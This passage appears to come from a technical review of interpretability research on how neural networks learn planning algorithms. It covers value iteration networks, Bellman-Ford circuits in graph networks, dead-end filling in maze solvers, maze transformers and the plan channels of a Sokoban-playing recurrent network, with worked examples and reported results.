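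Two interventions support this account. Giving the heads a query from a search that started on the other chain weakened their preference for the correct candidate. So did giving them candidate keys from a graph with the two candidates swapped. Making both changes restored the preference, as expected if the heads match the search against the candidates' surroundings. This resembles bidirectional search, but the thoughts showed no consistent match with a frontier moving backward from the candidates. It also isn't clear how much of a twelve-edge route the candidates' positions cover.

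## Networks designed or supervised to run value iteration and Bellman-Ford

Some researchers start from a known algorithm and either copy its form into a network's architecture or train a network on its intermediate steps. A match between network and algorithm is less surprising here than in the transformers described so far, which nobody designed to use backward chaining or path merging. It still isn't guaranteed, because training sets the weights and can make the copied parts compute something else.

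### Value iteration as a convolution

The best-known design is the value iteration network, or VIN, which Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Value Iteration Networks*. It plans on a map divided into square cells. Value iteration updates each cell from its neighbours, and so does a convolution, which computes a weighted sum over a cell and its neighbours with the same weights (the kernel) everywhere. One sweep can therefore take the form of a convolution followed by a maximum:

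Qₐ(c) = Σ [mₐ(d) R(c + d) + nₐ(d) V(c + d)]

V(c) ← maxₐ Qₐ(c)

Here c is a cell, and the sum runs over the nine offsets d from c to itself and its eight neighbours. R is a reward map, which a small convolutional network computes from a picture of the maze. Each action a has its own channel Qₐ with two kernels, mₐ for rewards and nₐ for values. In real value iteration, both would contain transition probabilities, and nₐ would include the discount. The network repeats the two lines K times with the same kernels. A final layer turns the Q scores at the agent's cell into probabilities for its next move.

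In an example grid, the top row is U, W and G and the bottom row is X, Y and Z, where W is a wall and G is the goal. The agent can move in four directions but not off the grid. The reward map gives 10 for the goal, −5 for the wall and −1 for every other cell. For the action "east", m has a 1 at the cell to the right, n has 0.9 there, and both are 0 elsewhere. The other directions work the same way. All values start at 0.

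In the first pass, each cell gets the highest reward among its neighbours. In the second, the scores at Y are −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for going east, −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 for going north and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 for going west. Y's value becomes the maximum, 8.

| Cell | Reward | Value after pass 1 | Value after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| W (wall) | −5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| G (goal) | 10 | −1 | 8 |
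| X | −1 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Y | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| Z | −1 | 10 | 9.1 |

At U, however, the highest-scoring move is impossible. Going east into the wall scores 4, while going south scores −1.9. More passes don't fix this, because the kernels are the same at every cell and can't encode that W is impassable. W therefore gets a value as if an agent could stand there. The network can only make walls unattractive, and on this grid the wall's penalty has to exceed 10.9 before south scores higher than east. Lee and colleagues found that a trained VIN does this by giving every wall a large negative reward. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) similarly argues that planners of this type are inconsistent with the equations behind value iteration because they lack the environment's transition probabilities.

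### What a trained value map contains

The VIN design helps networks navigate new maps. Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on 5,000 random grids, with seven shortest paths for each. On new 28×28 maps, the VIN reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network.

But the training signal contained only the correct moves, so V didn't have to hold values. Doubling the reward map and halving every m would leave the outputs unchanged, so the correct moves don't determine the scale of the rewards. The network also had ten Q channels for eight moves, and the final layer had to learn how to turn the channels into moves. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) adds that separate kernels let rewards and values follow different transition rules, so neither kernel is a transition model in the usual sense.

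Tamar and colleagues' evidence about what the network represents internally is a plot of its learned reward and values for one sample map. The reward is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The values peak at the goal and slope towards it around the obstacles. This supports their conclusion that the network learned a useful planning computation, but many quantities other than the true values would also rise towards the goal. Value-like activations have also appeared in a Sokoban network that was not designed to run value iteration.

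Ishida and Henriques (2021) ran a stricter check in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*. They trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and tested whether it scored every valid move above every move into an obstacle. It failed in 24.6% of states. Exact value iteration can't fail this way because it considers only valid moves. The VIN's value map also had false peaks, where the agent got stuck. Their design, CALVIN, separately predicts which moves are available, and it failed the same check in 1.6% of states.

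This check tests the order of the scores. Neither it nor the plot compares the numbers in the map with the true values, so a VIN could pass even if its map contained something other than those values.

### Changing the maximum and the walls

Lee and colleagues asked whether a planner needs the form of value iteration. Their gated path planning network (GPPN) replaces the maximum over actions with an LSTM, a recurrent unit whose learned gates control what it keeps and overwrites. Information still spreads from cell to cell, but the update need not resemble choosing the best action.

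With 25,000 training mazes of 15×15 cells and moves in four directions, the GPPN found optimal paths from 99.2% of states and the VIN from 93.9%. With 10,000 mazes, they found them from 97.8% and 90.3%. The VIN fell further behind with less data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if its resemblance to value iteration helped it generalise. Lee and colleagues allow that the resemblance may still help, and that the difficulty of training VINs may hide the benefit.

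They also compared the networks with exact value iteration, giving each 20 iterations. The comparison included a Hyper-VIN, which predicts a separate kernel for every cell from the maze and could therefore represent value iteration exactly. The percentages of states with optimal paths were:

| Method | Moves in four directions | Turning and moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration | 94.2 | 85.1 |
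| VIN | 85.8 | 97.8 |
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| GPPN | 98.9 | 98.1 |

Exact value iteration falls short of 100% presumably because 20 sweeps can't cover the longest routes. In the mazes where the agent has to turn, the VIN did better than exact value iteration, so it can't have been running one sweep of that algorithm per iteration. This is probably because a VIN has one value per cell, rather than one for each orientation in each cell, so information doesn't need extra iterations to get around corners. The GPPN used kernels 11 cells wide, which let information travel five cells per iteration.

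The Hyper-VIN is the clearest example of a design that allows a network to run value iteration but doesn't ensure that it learns to. Weights as good as those of value iteration existed, but training often failed to find them.

*Value Propagation Networks*, by Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), moves closer to value iteration by giving each cell its own propagation factor p, between 0 and 1. In the simpler of its two designs, MVProp, the update is

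v(c) ← max{v(c), max over neighbours c′ of [r(c) + p(c)(v(c′) − r(c))]},

where r is a learned reward that can't be negative. Suppose r is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and p is 0 at the wall and 0.9 in the other cells. On the small grid, G then has the value 1, Z 0.9, Y 0.81, X 0.73 and U 0.66, while W stays at 0. These are correct discounted values, and an agent at U goes south.

The factor matters most on large maps. A penalty learned on small maps can be high enough to prevent shortcuts through walls there, but on a larger map, going around a wall may lower a route's value by more than the penalty does. MVProp cannot rely on such a penalty, because a wall can block a route only by having a low p. In Nardelli and colleagues' tests, the VIN reached the goal on 63.6% of 16×16 maps and 4.0% of 64×64 maps, whereas MVProp reached it on all of them. The other design, VProp, still allows walls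 to act through rewards, and its success rate fell from 94.4% to 53.2%.

The training method explains part of the VIN's deficit. All these networks learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards for their own attempts, and Tamar and colleagues' VIN also did worse when trained this way, with 82.5% success on 16×16 maps instead of 99.3%. But MVProp's success on large maps is good indirect evidence that its walls block values correctly.

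### Training on the algorithm's steps

Neural algorithmic reasoning trains networks on data produced by running an algorithm. It usually uses a graph neural network, which stores a vector for each vertex. In every round, each vertex receives messages from its neighbours, combines them (for instance, by taking their sum or minimum) and updates its vector. Value iteration and Bellman-Ford follow the same pattern.

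The training data include **hints**, the reference algorithm's intermediate states, such as the distances Bellman-Ford stores after each round. Hints can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, as *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) notes for sorting. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) says that the network normally runs for as many steps as the algorithm, and that researchers hope learning the steps will let it handle much larger graphs than it was trained on.

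Hints share a weakness with probes, since the network's next round may not use what a decoder can read after this one.

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) introduced the approach of training a network to imitate an algorithm and then attaching new input and output layers for real data. Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to value iteration in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*. They generated artificial decision problems, ran value iteration on them and trained a graph network to predict each table of values from the previous one. They then placed the network's central part inside a game-playing agent.

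They also froze that part's weights, because training on the agent's rewards could have moved it away from value iteration. The frozen part might still not match value iteration, since its input vectors now come from a different encoder. The researchers checked this by using linear regression to decode the true values from the agent's states before and after planning, and they report close alignment with value iteration. This tests the match more directly than plotting a VIN's map, though it is still only a probe.

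### The ten connections of a Bellman-Ford network

A graph network that computes shortest distances is small enough to take apart. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) look for circuits in such networks, down to single connections. Bellman-Ford and their network have these updates:

Bellman-Ford: d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Network: h(v) ← f(h(v), min over neighbours u of g(h(u), w(u, v)))

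Here w(u, v) is the length of an edge, and f and g are small networks. The architecture already computes the minimum, so the network mainly has to learn addition. It has 18,240 connections and two layers, which are enough for two rounds. Training also penalises large weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. According to He and colleagues, *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proved that a network trained this way on a few well-chosen graphs must implement Bellman-Ford.

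To find the circuit, the researchers corrupt each test graph by setting all its edge costs to zero and swapping the starting values, so that the source gets 1,000 and every other vertex gets 0. For each connection, they multiply the resulting change in the sending neuron's activation by how sensitive the output error is to the receiving neuron. This product estimates the effect of activation patching and avoids a separate run for every connection. They average the scores over vertices and graphs, select the connections with the highest averages, and add whole paths from input to output so that the circuit can run on its own.

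The resulting circuit had ten connections, the minimum that the theory predicts. The training graphs had at most six vertices, while the test graphs had up to 200. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871, but this increase is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the weight penalty had left little else in the network. For the same reason, choosing the largest weights also found the circuit. The ten connections are better evidence because they are few enough to read and work on graphs far larger than those in training.

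Four other random initialisations produced functionally identical circuits in different neurons. An alignment map from one network would therefore fail on another, even though both run the same algorithm. The network already worked well on large graphs after 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit kept shrinking, from 73 connections at that point to 31 after 2,000 passes and ten after 3,000.

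In an earlier version of the experiment, a vertex's own distance wasn't among the values in the minimum, so the network had to make that comparison itself. It learned a 17-connection circuit containing the formula

min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y),

where x is the best distance offered by a neighbour and y is the vertex's own. If x is 7 and y is 4, for example, the result is 7 − 3 = 4. Training can thus build a missing piece of the algorithm, at least when the architecture provides the rest.

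### A shortcut in place of breadth-first search

He and colleagues then trained a network to report both shortest distances and reachability, with breadth-first search as the reference algorithm for the second task. It classified reachability perfectly on the test graphs. Its circuit had 11 connections, almost the same as the Bellman-Ford circuit, and the extra output was

reachability score = −0.2927 × (distance neuron) + 2.6463.

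The score is positive while the distance neuron is below about 9, so the network reports a vertex as reachable if its computed distance is small, rather than running a separate breadth-first search. This shortcut usually works because unreached vertices keep a very large starting distance. However, the formula implies that large enough edge weights would make the network label a reachable vertex unreachable. Breadth-first search can't make this mistake because it ignores edge weights. The test graphs didn't expose the difference, although they were much larger than the training graphs.

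Alone, this circuit classified 98.3% of vertices correctly. Removing it reduced accuracy to 82.0%, the score for calling every vertex reachable.

The methods also work on a larger network with 99,712 connections, which He and colleagues trained on seven graph tasks, but its match with the reference algorithms is much less certain. On graphs of 80 vertices, five times the largest training size, the network scored 98.3% on breadth-first search, 82.6% on Bellman-Ford and 36.4% on depth-first search. The researchers judged circuits by whether they reproduced the network's outputs, so a good circuit for depth-first search reproduces mostly wrong answers. The circuits for Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm overlapped considerably. Both algorithms find the same shortest paths, so the network may use one procedure for both, even though they were labeled as separate tasks in training.

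## Maze-solving networks and the filling of dead ends

Value iteration networks have an algorithm's form built in, but other researchers have trained plain recurrent networks on pictures of solved mazes, leaving them to learn the whole procedure. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) introduced such networks. In its plots of their output, two routes seem to grow from the red square at one end of the path, as if a search were spreading from there. Later studies suggest that the best-studied network instead uses dead-end filling, erasing corridors from their closed ends inward until only the path is left.

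Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, built that network, which later work calls DT-Net. Its input is an image with black walls, white corridors, and a red and a green square for the two ends of the path. The target is an image of the same size in which only the path is white. The network computes

output = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where x is the maze. One convolutional layer, p, turns the image into a hidden state. A block of convolutional layers, r, updates that state m times with the same weights, and three more layers, h, turn it into a score for each cell that says how likely the cell is to be on the path. A convolution combines only nearby cells, so information needs many iterations to cross a large maze. Because h works on the hidden state at any point, researchers can read off a provisional answer after every iteration.

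Earlier networks of this kind failed when they ran for many more iterations than in training, and a network trained on 9×9 mazes could not solve mazes larger than 13×13. Bansal and colleagues fed the maze image into every iteration, so the hidden state no longer had to preserve it. During training, they also ran the network for a random number of iterations and then trained it to reach the solution from there in another random number of iterations. This discourages steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. Their networks were trained only on 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 iterations, but could solve mazes as large as 201×201 by running for longer.

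None of the training mazes contained a loop, and the start always had a single exit, two properties that turned out to matter.

### From the closed ends inward

One researcher retrained this architecture on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a single 33×33 maze and plotted the output after each of 40 iterations. The pictures suggested a simple rule, which is easier to follow on a smaller maze:

```
S – J – K – L – G
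    |       |
    M   N – P – Q
```

1. The network marks the start S and the goal G as path, and the dead ends M, N and Q as not path.
2. The marks spread along the corridors, but they can't pass a junction until all but one of its corridors have a mark. P has marks from N and Q, neither of them path, so P becomes "not path". J has a path mark from S and the opposite mark from M, so J becomes path. L has a mark only from G and stays undecided.
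3. L now has marks from G and P and becomes path. K takes its mark from J. The route S-J-K-L-G is complete.

The researcher learned only afterwards that this procedure is called dead-end filling, so a familiar algorithm is less likely to have shaped how they interpreted the pictures. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also describes a recurrent maze network that seems to fill dead ends.

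Unlike plain dead-end filling, this version also spreads path marks from S and G, though side branches delay them. This spreading may be why the earlier plots seemed to show routes growing from an endpoint.

The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of output images for one maze, and the researcher didn't probe or change the hidden state. Provisional answers were a poor guide to the computation in Sesodia and colleagues' looped transformers, but they are probably more reliable here because training scored this network after varying numbers of iterations.

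### What a loop does

Opening a corridor between M and N changes the result:

```
S – J – K – L – G
    |       |
    M – N – P – Q
```

Q is now the only dead end. Closing it leaves every remaining junction except S and G with at least two open corridors, so the filling stops. Both sides of the loop stay open, even though the route through K has only four corridors and the route through M has six.

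Dead-end filling can't distinguish K from M because each has two open neighbours. To select the right one, an algorithm would have to use the distance to the goal, which is two corridors from K and four from M.

### Agreement on 143,000 mazes

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested DT-Net on mazes with loops, made by carving a loop-free maze and then opening each wall with probability p. Accuracy fell rapidly as p rose above 0, and running the network for more than 30 iterations didn't help. In the wrong answers, the loops stayed in the output.

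Knutson and colleagues therefore wrote a dead-end filling program and compared it with DT-Net on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The two outputs were identical for 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong. They limit their conclusion to mazes whose start has a single exit.

The mazes with loops provide most of the evidence, since all correct solvers give the same output on the others. On the looped maze above, a shortest-path algorithm marks five junctions and dead-end filling marks eight. Even if a network always marks S and G, it can mark or leave out each of the other seven junctions, which gives 128 possible outputs, only one of which matches dead-end filling. A network that simply failed on loops would be very unlikely to produce that output in maze after maze. The 98.8% is an average over mazes with and without loops, but agreement was nearly perfect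 across the whole range Knutson and colleagues tested.

They made the same comparison for PI-Net, a network by Anil and colleagues with the same number of parameters and the same training mazes. PI-Net is an implicit network, meaning its answer comes from a hidden state that another iteration would leave unchanged. Its outputs exactly matched those of dead-end filling much less often, but they usually looked similar, with some pieces of white corridor missing. Under exact agreement, one wrong cell counts as a complete mismatch, so the low figure doesn't show that PI-Net uses a different algorithm. Counting matching cells would capture the resemblance better, but it would also give a high score to any solver that gets most of the maze right.

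A network that produces the same output as dead-end filling may still use different steps. On the first of the two small mazes, it could close N, Q and P one at a time or cut off the whole branch at L at once. The final picture would be the same, because dead-end filling gives the same result in any order. Knutson and colleagues therefore claim only that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling. A stronger claim would require the network's successive states to match the algorithm's, and they cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and colleagues as some evidence of such a match.

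Another difference is that dead-end filling stops when it has no cells left to close, while DT-Net's hidden state can keep changing. After more than 3,000 iterations on loop-free mazes, the hidden state was usually still alternating between two points, although the network's answers were correct. It must therefore contain something besides a fixed record of open and closed cells.

### Starts with several exits

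DT-Net solved every loop-free test maze, up to a size of 99×99, when the start had a single exit and the network ran for 3,000 iterations. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several exits, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. These mazes had no loops either, so dead-end filling would have solved them all, and DT-Net must have done something else on the more than a quarter it failed to solve.

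The path marks that seem to spread from the start could explain this. If the start has only one exit, that exit must be on the path, and a network can mark it without checking. In the six-junction maze, C – A – S – B – D – G, the same shortcut would mark both A and B. This explanation fits the findings that mistakes were often at the start or right next to it and that accuracy fell as the number of exits rose. But some outputs lacked large parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the failures, so the explanation is only a guess.

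They also retrained DT-Net on mazes with loops. Raising p from 0 to just 0.01 in the training mazes greatly improved its overall accuracy. But the retrained networks did worse on mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers couldn't match their outputs to any algorithm.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. This is plausible for DT-Net, whose training mazes had no loops. But the training mazes can't be the whole explanation, because IT-Net, an implicit variant of DT-Net, also trained on loop-free mazes and solved mazes with loops better than the other networks.

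### Dead-end filling with 18 parameters

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) shows that a model with only 18 parameters can learn to fill dead ends. The model, CRAM, assigns an energy to every possible marking of a maze, in which each open cell is either on (path) or off. The energy is the sum of learned values for the states of single cells and of pairs of cells within a 3×3 window. These values are the same everywhere in the maze, which is why the model needs so few parameters. The hierarchical reasoning model, a looped network that Hoover and colleagues trained on the same task, has 27 million parameters.

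CRAM trains on solved mazes, without the intermediate steps of a solution. For each open cell, training lowers the energy of the correct state relative to the wrong one, with all other cells set correctly. In a loop-free maze, a path cell that isn't an endpoint has two neighbours on the path, while an open cell off the path has at most one. A few local energy terms can capture this difference.

To solve a new maze, the model starts with every open cell on. It repeatedly switches a randomly chosen cell that would have lower energy in its other state, until no such cell is left. Hoover and colleagues report that each switch turns off one dead-end cell. The model solved all 1,000 test mazes, each 30×30 cells.

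This is a closer match than DT-Net's because the intermediate states are visible. After every move, the board is exactly the record of open and closed cells that dead-end filling keeps. But the algorithm depends on the starting board as well as the energy. The model finds the path because it starts from a full board. On every maze the researchers used for development, an empty board had lower energy than the solution, so a program that only minimized energy would miss the path.

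On Maze-Hard, a set of mazes with loops, the same model solved none of the 1,000 test mazes. Hoover and colleagues then gave each open cell c a hidden number z(c), with the update

z(c) ← (1/m) × [sum of z over the open neighbours of c, plus 1 if c is the goal],

where m is a learned number greater than 4. If every z starts at 0, a cell d steps from the goal first gets a positive number after d + 1 updates, and the numbers generally shrink with distance. On the looped maze above, with m = 5, K settles at 0.0096 and M at 0.0009. The two sides of the loop now look different from J.

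This resembles value iteration, but each cell adds up its neighbours' numbers instead of taking the best one. Many routes to the goal can therefore raise a cell's number, even if none is especially short.

Once the numbers have settled, each cell's strongest link goes to the neighbour with the highest z, adjusted by learned preferences for certain directions. The preferences are necessary because these mazes have hundreds of equally short routes, and only one counts as correct. The strongest links form a tree rooted at the goal, and the model then switches off cells from the leaves inward. With m = 5 and no directional preference, no cell on the small maze has its strongest link across the corridor between M and N. Ignoring that corridor leaves the earlier loop-free maze, which dead-end filling can solve.

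The extended model has 29 parameters and solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs, but the researchers designed the hidden numbers themselves, knowing that dead-end filling does not track distances. They consider it an open problem to learn such quantities without knowing the task in advance.

### A map of the maze inside a transformer

*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also raised the possibility that transformers discard dead ends in their early layers. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) examined two maze-solving transformers and found a map of the maze in the first layer. The six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of loop-free mazes, respectively. They read a maze as a text list of connections between cells, in random order with a semicolon after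 each connection, and then write out the path.

In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the two cells named just before it. The hidden state at the semicolon then encodes the connection between those cells. To isolate this information, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Terry represents each connection with a single feature. Stan uses two, one for the specific connection and one that is active for all connections.

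The researchers then switched these features on or off and let the transformer write its path. In one example, they switched on the feature for a corridor that the maze didn't have, and Terry changed its path as if the corridor were there. Adding corridors worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding one worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan fails on mazes whose text lists more connections than its training mazes did. Removing one never worked in Stan, because the test mazes had to contain an extra connection, which made them too long.

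The two transformers evidently use their maps, but every reference algorithm needs a map. Breadth-first search and value iteration would both change their route if someone added a shortcut, so these interventions can't distinguish between them. The interventions do provide some evidence against dead-end filling. In a loop-free maze, a new corridor can change the shortest route only by creating a loop. If Terry takes the shortcut, it has selected one side of that loop, which dead-end filling alone can't do. A rule of thumb could do this, such as preferring corridors that lead in the direction of the goal. To identify the algorithm, researchers would have to find what the later layers compute from the map, such as a frontier or a table of distances.

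## How a Sokoban network builds and prunes its plans

Spies and colleagues found a map inside their maze-solving transformers, but not the computation that turns it into a route. Researchers understand more about how a recurrent network plans routes in Sokoban. They can read the planned routes from its hidden state, and they have traced many of the weights used to extend, shorten and choose between routes.

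A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and targets, and the player wins by pushing every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push, for example into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The network's levels come from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, each with four boxes in a walled room of 8×8 squares.

### Nine layers of computation per move

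The network is a deep repeating ConvLSTM, or **DRC**, an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM places an LSTM, the gated recurrent unit that the GPPN also uses, at every square of the board and connects neighbouring squares with the same 3×3 kernels everywhere. The DRC(3,3) version stacks three of these layers and runs the stack for three passes, called ticks, before each move. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede every move. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

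Each of the three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. The values of one such number across the whole board form a grid called a channel, so the layers have 96 channels in all. A 3×3 kernel passes information only one square at a time, so long routes need several ticks.

The network learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it gets rewards but no transition model or search procedure. It earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for solving the level, and loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Unlike a value iteration network, the DRC has no planning algorithm built into its layers.

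Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters. It solves 76.6% of Boxoban's medium levels and 42.8% of its hard ones. If it sees the opening position six extra times before its first move, these figures rise to 81.3% and 49.7%. The improvement from these "thinking steps" could come from search or from refining a guess in some other way.

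### Plans that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the hidden state of a DRC(3,3) that they had trained themselves. They expected such a network to store a plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for each square:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
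- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each concept's value is either one of the four directions or "never". The correct value depends on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could only label a position after the game had ended.

Linear probes trained on the 32 numbers at one square of one layer did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so they weren't just computing the moves from the position. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores a planned push at the square where the push will happen.

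When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change from tick to tick on levels designed to make the changes easy to see. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. The network also replaced routes that wouldn't work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, but the box would then have blocked the player from reaching the side that needed the next push. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor.

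This is why Bush and colleagues described the procedure as resembling parallelized bidirectional search. They based that description on examples, but they also measured whether plans improve with time. When they made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions matched its later moves increasingly well.

The network has learned to give itself more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. They scored the plans with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the future pushes and predicts few false ones. F1 was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other games, and then rose faster than usual. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed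 about three quarters of the early circles.

### Steering the player with the probes

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, the routes were for the player to reach the boxes, and in the other half they were for a box. The network normally takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. Until the player or box had moved on from the start of the long route, they also added the vector for the direction to take there. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used random vectors of similar size as a control.

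| Layer | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly worked better, although the success of random vectors varied widely between sets. So the network acts on the plan that the probes read. But almost any planner would take the long route if its plan ruled out the short one, so the experiment doesn't show how the network builds its plans.

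In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version on Boxoban's hard levels. They changed the planned direction of a box at a single square, and the network followed the change 49.3% of the time on average. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box.

They were less sure than Bush and colleagues that the network searches, by which they meant generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They couldn't find a value for each plan with a probe, and the levels that needed more thinking steps weren't the ones on which A* expands more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, but allowed that it might with a different heuristic.

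### Path channels

A year later, several of the same researchers had a more favourable answer. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each channel of the 2024 network, then the kernels that connect the channels. They sorted the 96 channels into groups by hand. Twenty describe future box pushes, ten describe the player's future steps, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the **path channels**. The other 37 mostly mark targets, hold the next move or have no clear meaning.

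Each path channel corresponds to a direction. If a box-right channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right. In some channels, large negative values indicate the push. The network stores a route as a series of squares, each pointing to the next, so a long route takes no more memory than a short one.

Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, but a square can have only one next push. To handle this, the network uses short-term channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and long-term channels for later moves, up to about fifty steps ahead. Suppose the first box will go right from a square and the second will go down. The long-term box-down channel is active at that square from early on, while the short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression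 ends and the second push passes into the short-term box-down channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked these labels in several ways, because people had assigned them by eye. They fitted each channel's activations with a linear combination of features, some describing the current board and some the network's future moves. For the box channels, the fitted values had an average correlation of 66% with the actual activations, compared with 21% when the fit used only the current-board features.

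The researchers also erased the memory of chosen groups of channels by replacing their hidden state with the one they would have had if the network had started with a blank memory one move earlier. The channels could still compute something from the recent position, but they lost everything built up before it. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. Most of the memory the network relies on to solve levels is therefore in the path channels.

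Finally, they changed the activations directly to make the player do something else. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels, compared with 82.5% for the probes from 2024. The margins of error overlap and the test positions may differ in difficulty, so the small difference is weak evidence that the channels work better. More importantly, hand-labelled channels did about as well as trained probes, and labelling by hand involves no training that could have added the plan to the reading. The player channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time, partly because they have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

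To turn the plan into a move, the network first copies the planned pushes into its player channels, shifted to the square where the player has to stand. These channels also add a path from the player to the box. Four other channels keep only the direction at the player's square, and four more spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it. Interventions on these two groups of four succeeded 98.9% and 99.7% of the time.

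### How a route starts, grows and stops

The encoder, which turns the picture of the level into input for the three layers, starts each route at both the box and the target. Its kernels activate a box-right channel to the right of a box and to the left of a target, and they activate the channels for the other directions in the same way.

**Plan extension kernels** then lengthen the plan. If box-right is active at a square, one kernel activates it at the next square to the right, because the box will be there after the push. Another activates it at the square to the left, from which a push would have brought the box to the current square. Turning kernels activate a different direction at the next square. They have smaller weights, so routes continue straight until something stops them.

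The routes would extend into walls and past targets if nothing stopped them. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative numbers at those squares.

With the LSTM's gates and two of the four directions left out, the new value of box-right at a square c has roughly this form:

r′(c) = f[start(c) + a·r(west) + a·r(east) + b·d(north) + b·d(east) − w·d(c) − s·stop(c)]

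Here r and d are the box-right and box-down activations, and the compass points are the neighbours of c. The terms with a extend the route in a straight line, forward from the west and backward from the east. The terms with b add turns, so b is smaller than a. The next term makes box-down at c suppress box-right at c, and the last one applies at walls and targets. The function f keeps the result within bounds. This rule adds up the neighbours' support, whereas value iteration takes the best neighbour.

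### One box with two equal routes

Suppose a box at B has to reach a target at T, and a wall fills the middle square:

```
B  E  F
H  #  J
K  M  T
```

The floor around these squares is open, so the player can get to every side of the box. There are two shortest routes, each four pushes long. The box can go right from B and E and then down from F and J, or down from B and H and then right from K and M. The network's computation, slowed down to one square at a time, runs as follows:

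1. The encoder activates both box-right and box-down at B. It also activates box-right at M and box-down at J, since either push would put the box on the target.
2. The forward kernels extend box-right from B to E and box-down from B to H. The backward kernels extend box-right from M to K and box-down from J to F.
3. Box-right at E now leads to box-down at F, and box-down at H leads to box-right at K. The turning kernels strengthen these connections, and both routes are complete.

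The plan is now contradictory at B, where both directions are active. The network resolves this with a **winner-takes-all** mechanism, in which the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small advantage grows quickly. Box-down supports itself slightly more than box-right does, which breaks the tie.

A toy calculation shows the effect. Let both activations start at 0.5, and in each round let

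down ← σ(10 × (1.04 × down − right)) and right ← σ(10 × (right − down)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factors 10 and 1.04 are only for illustration.

| Round | Box-down at B | Box-right at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
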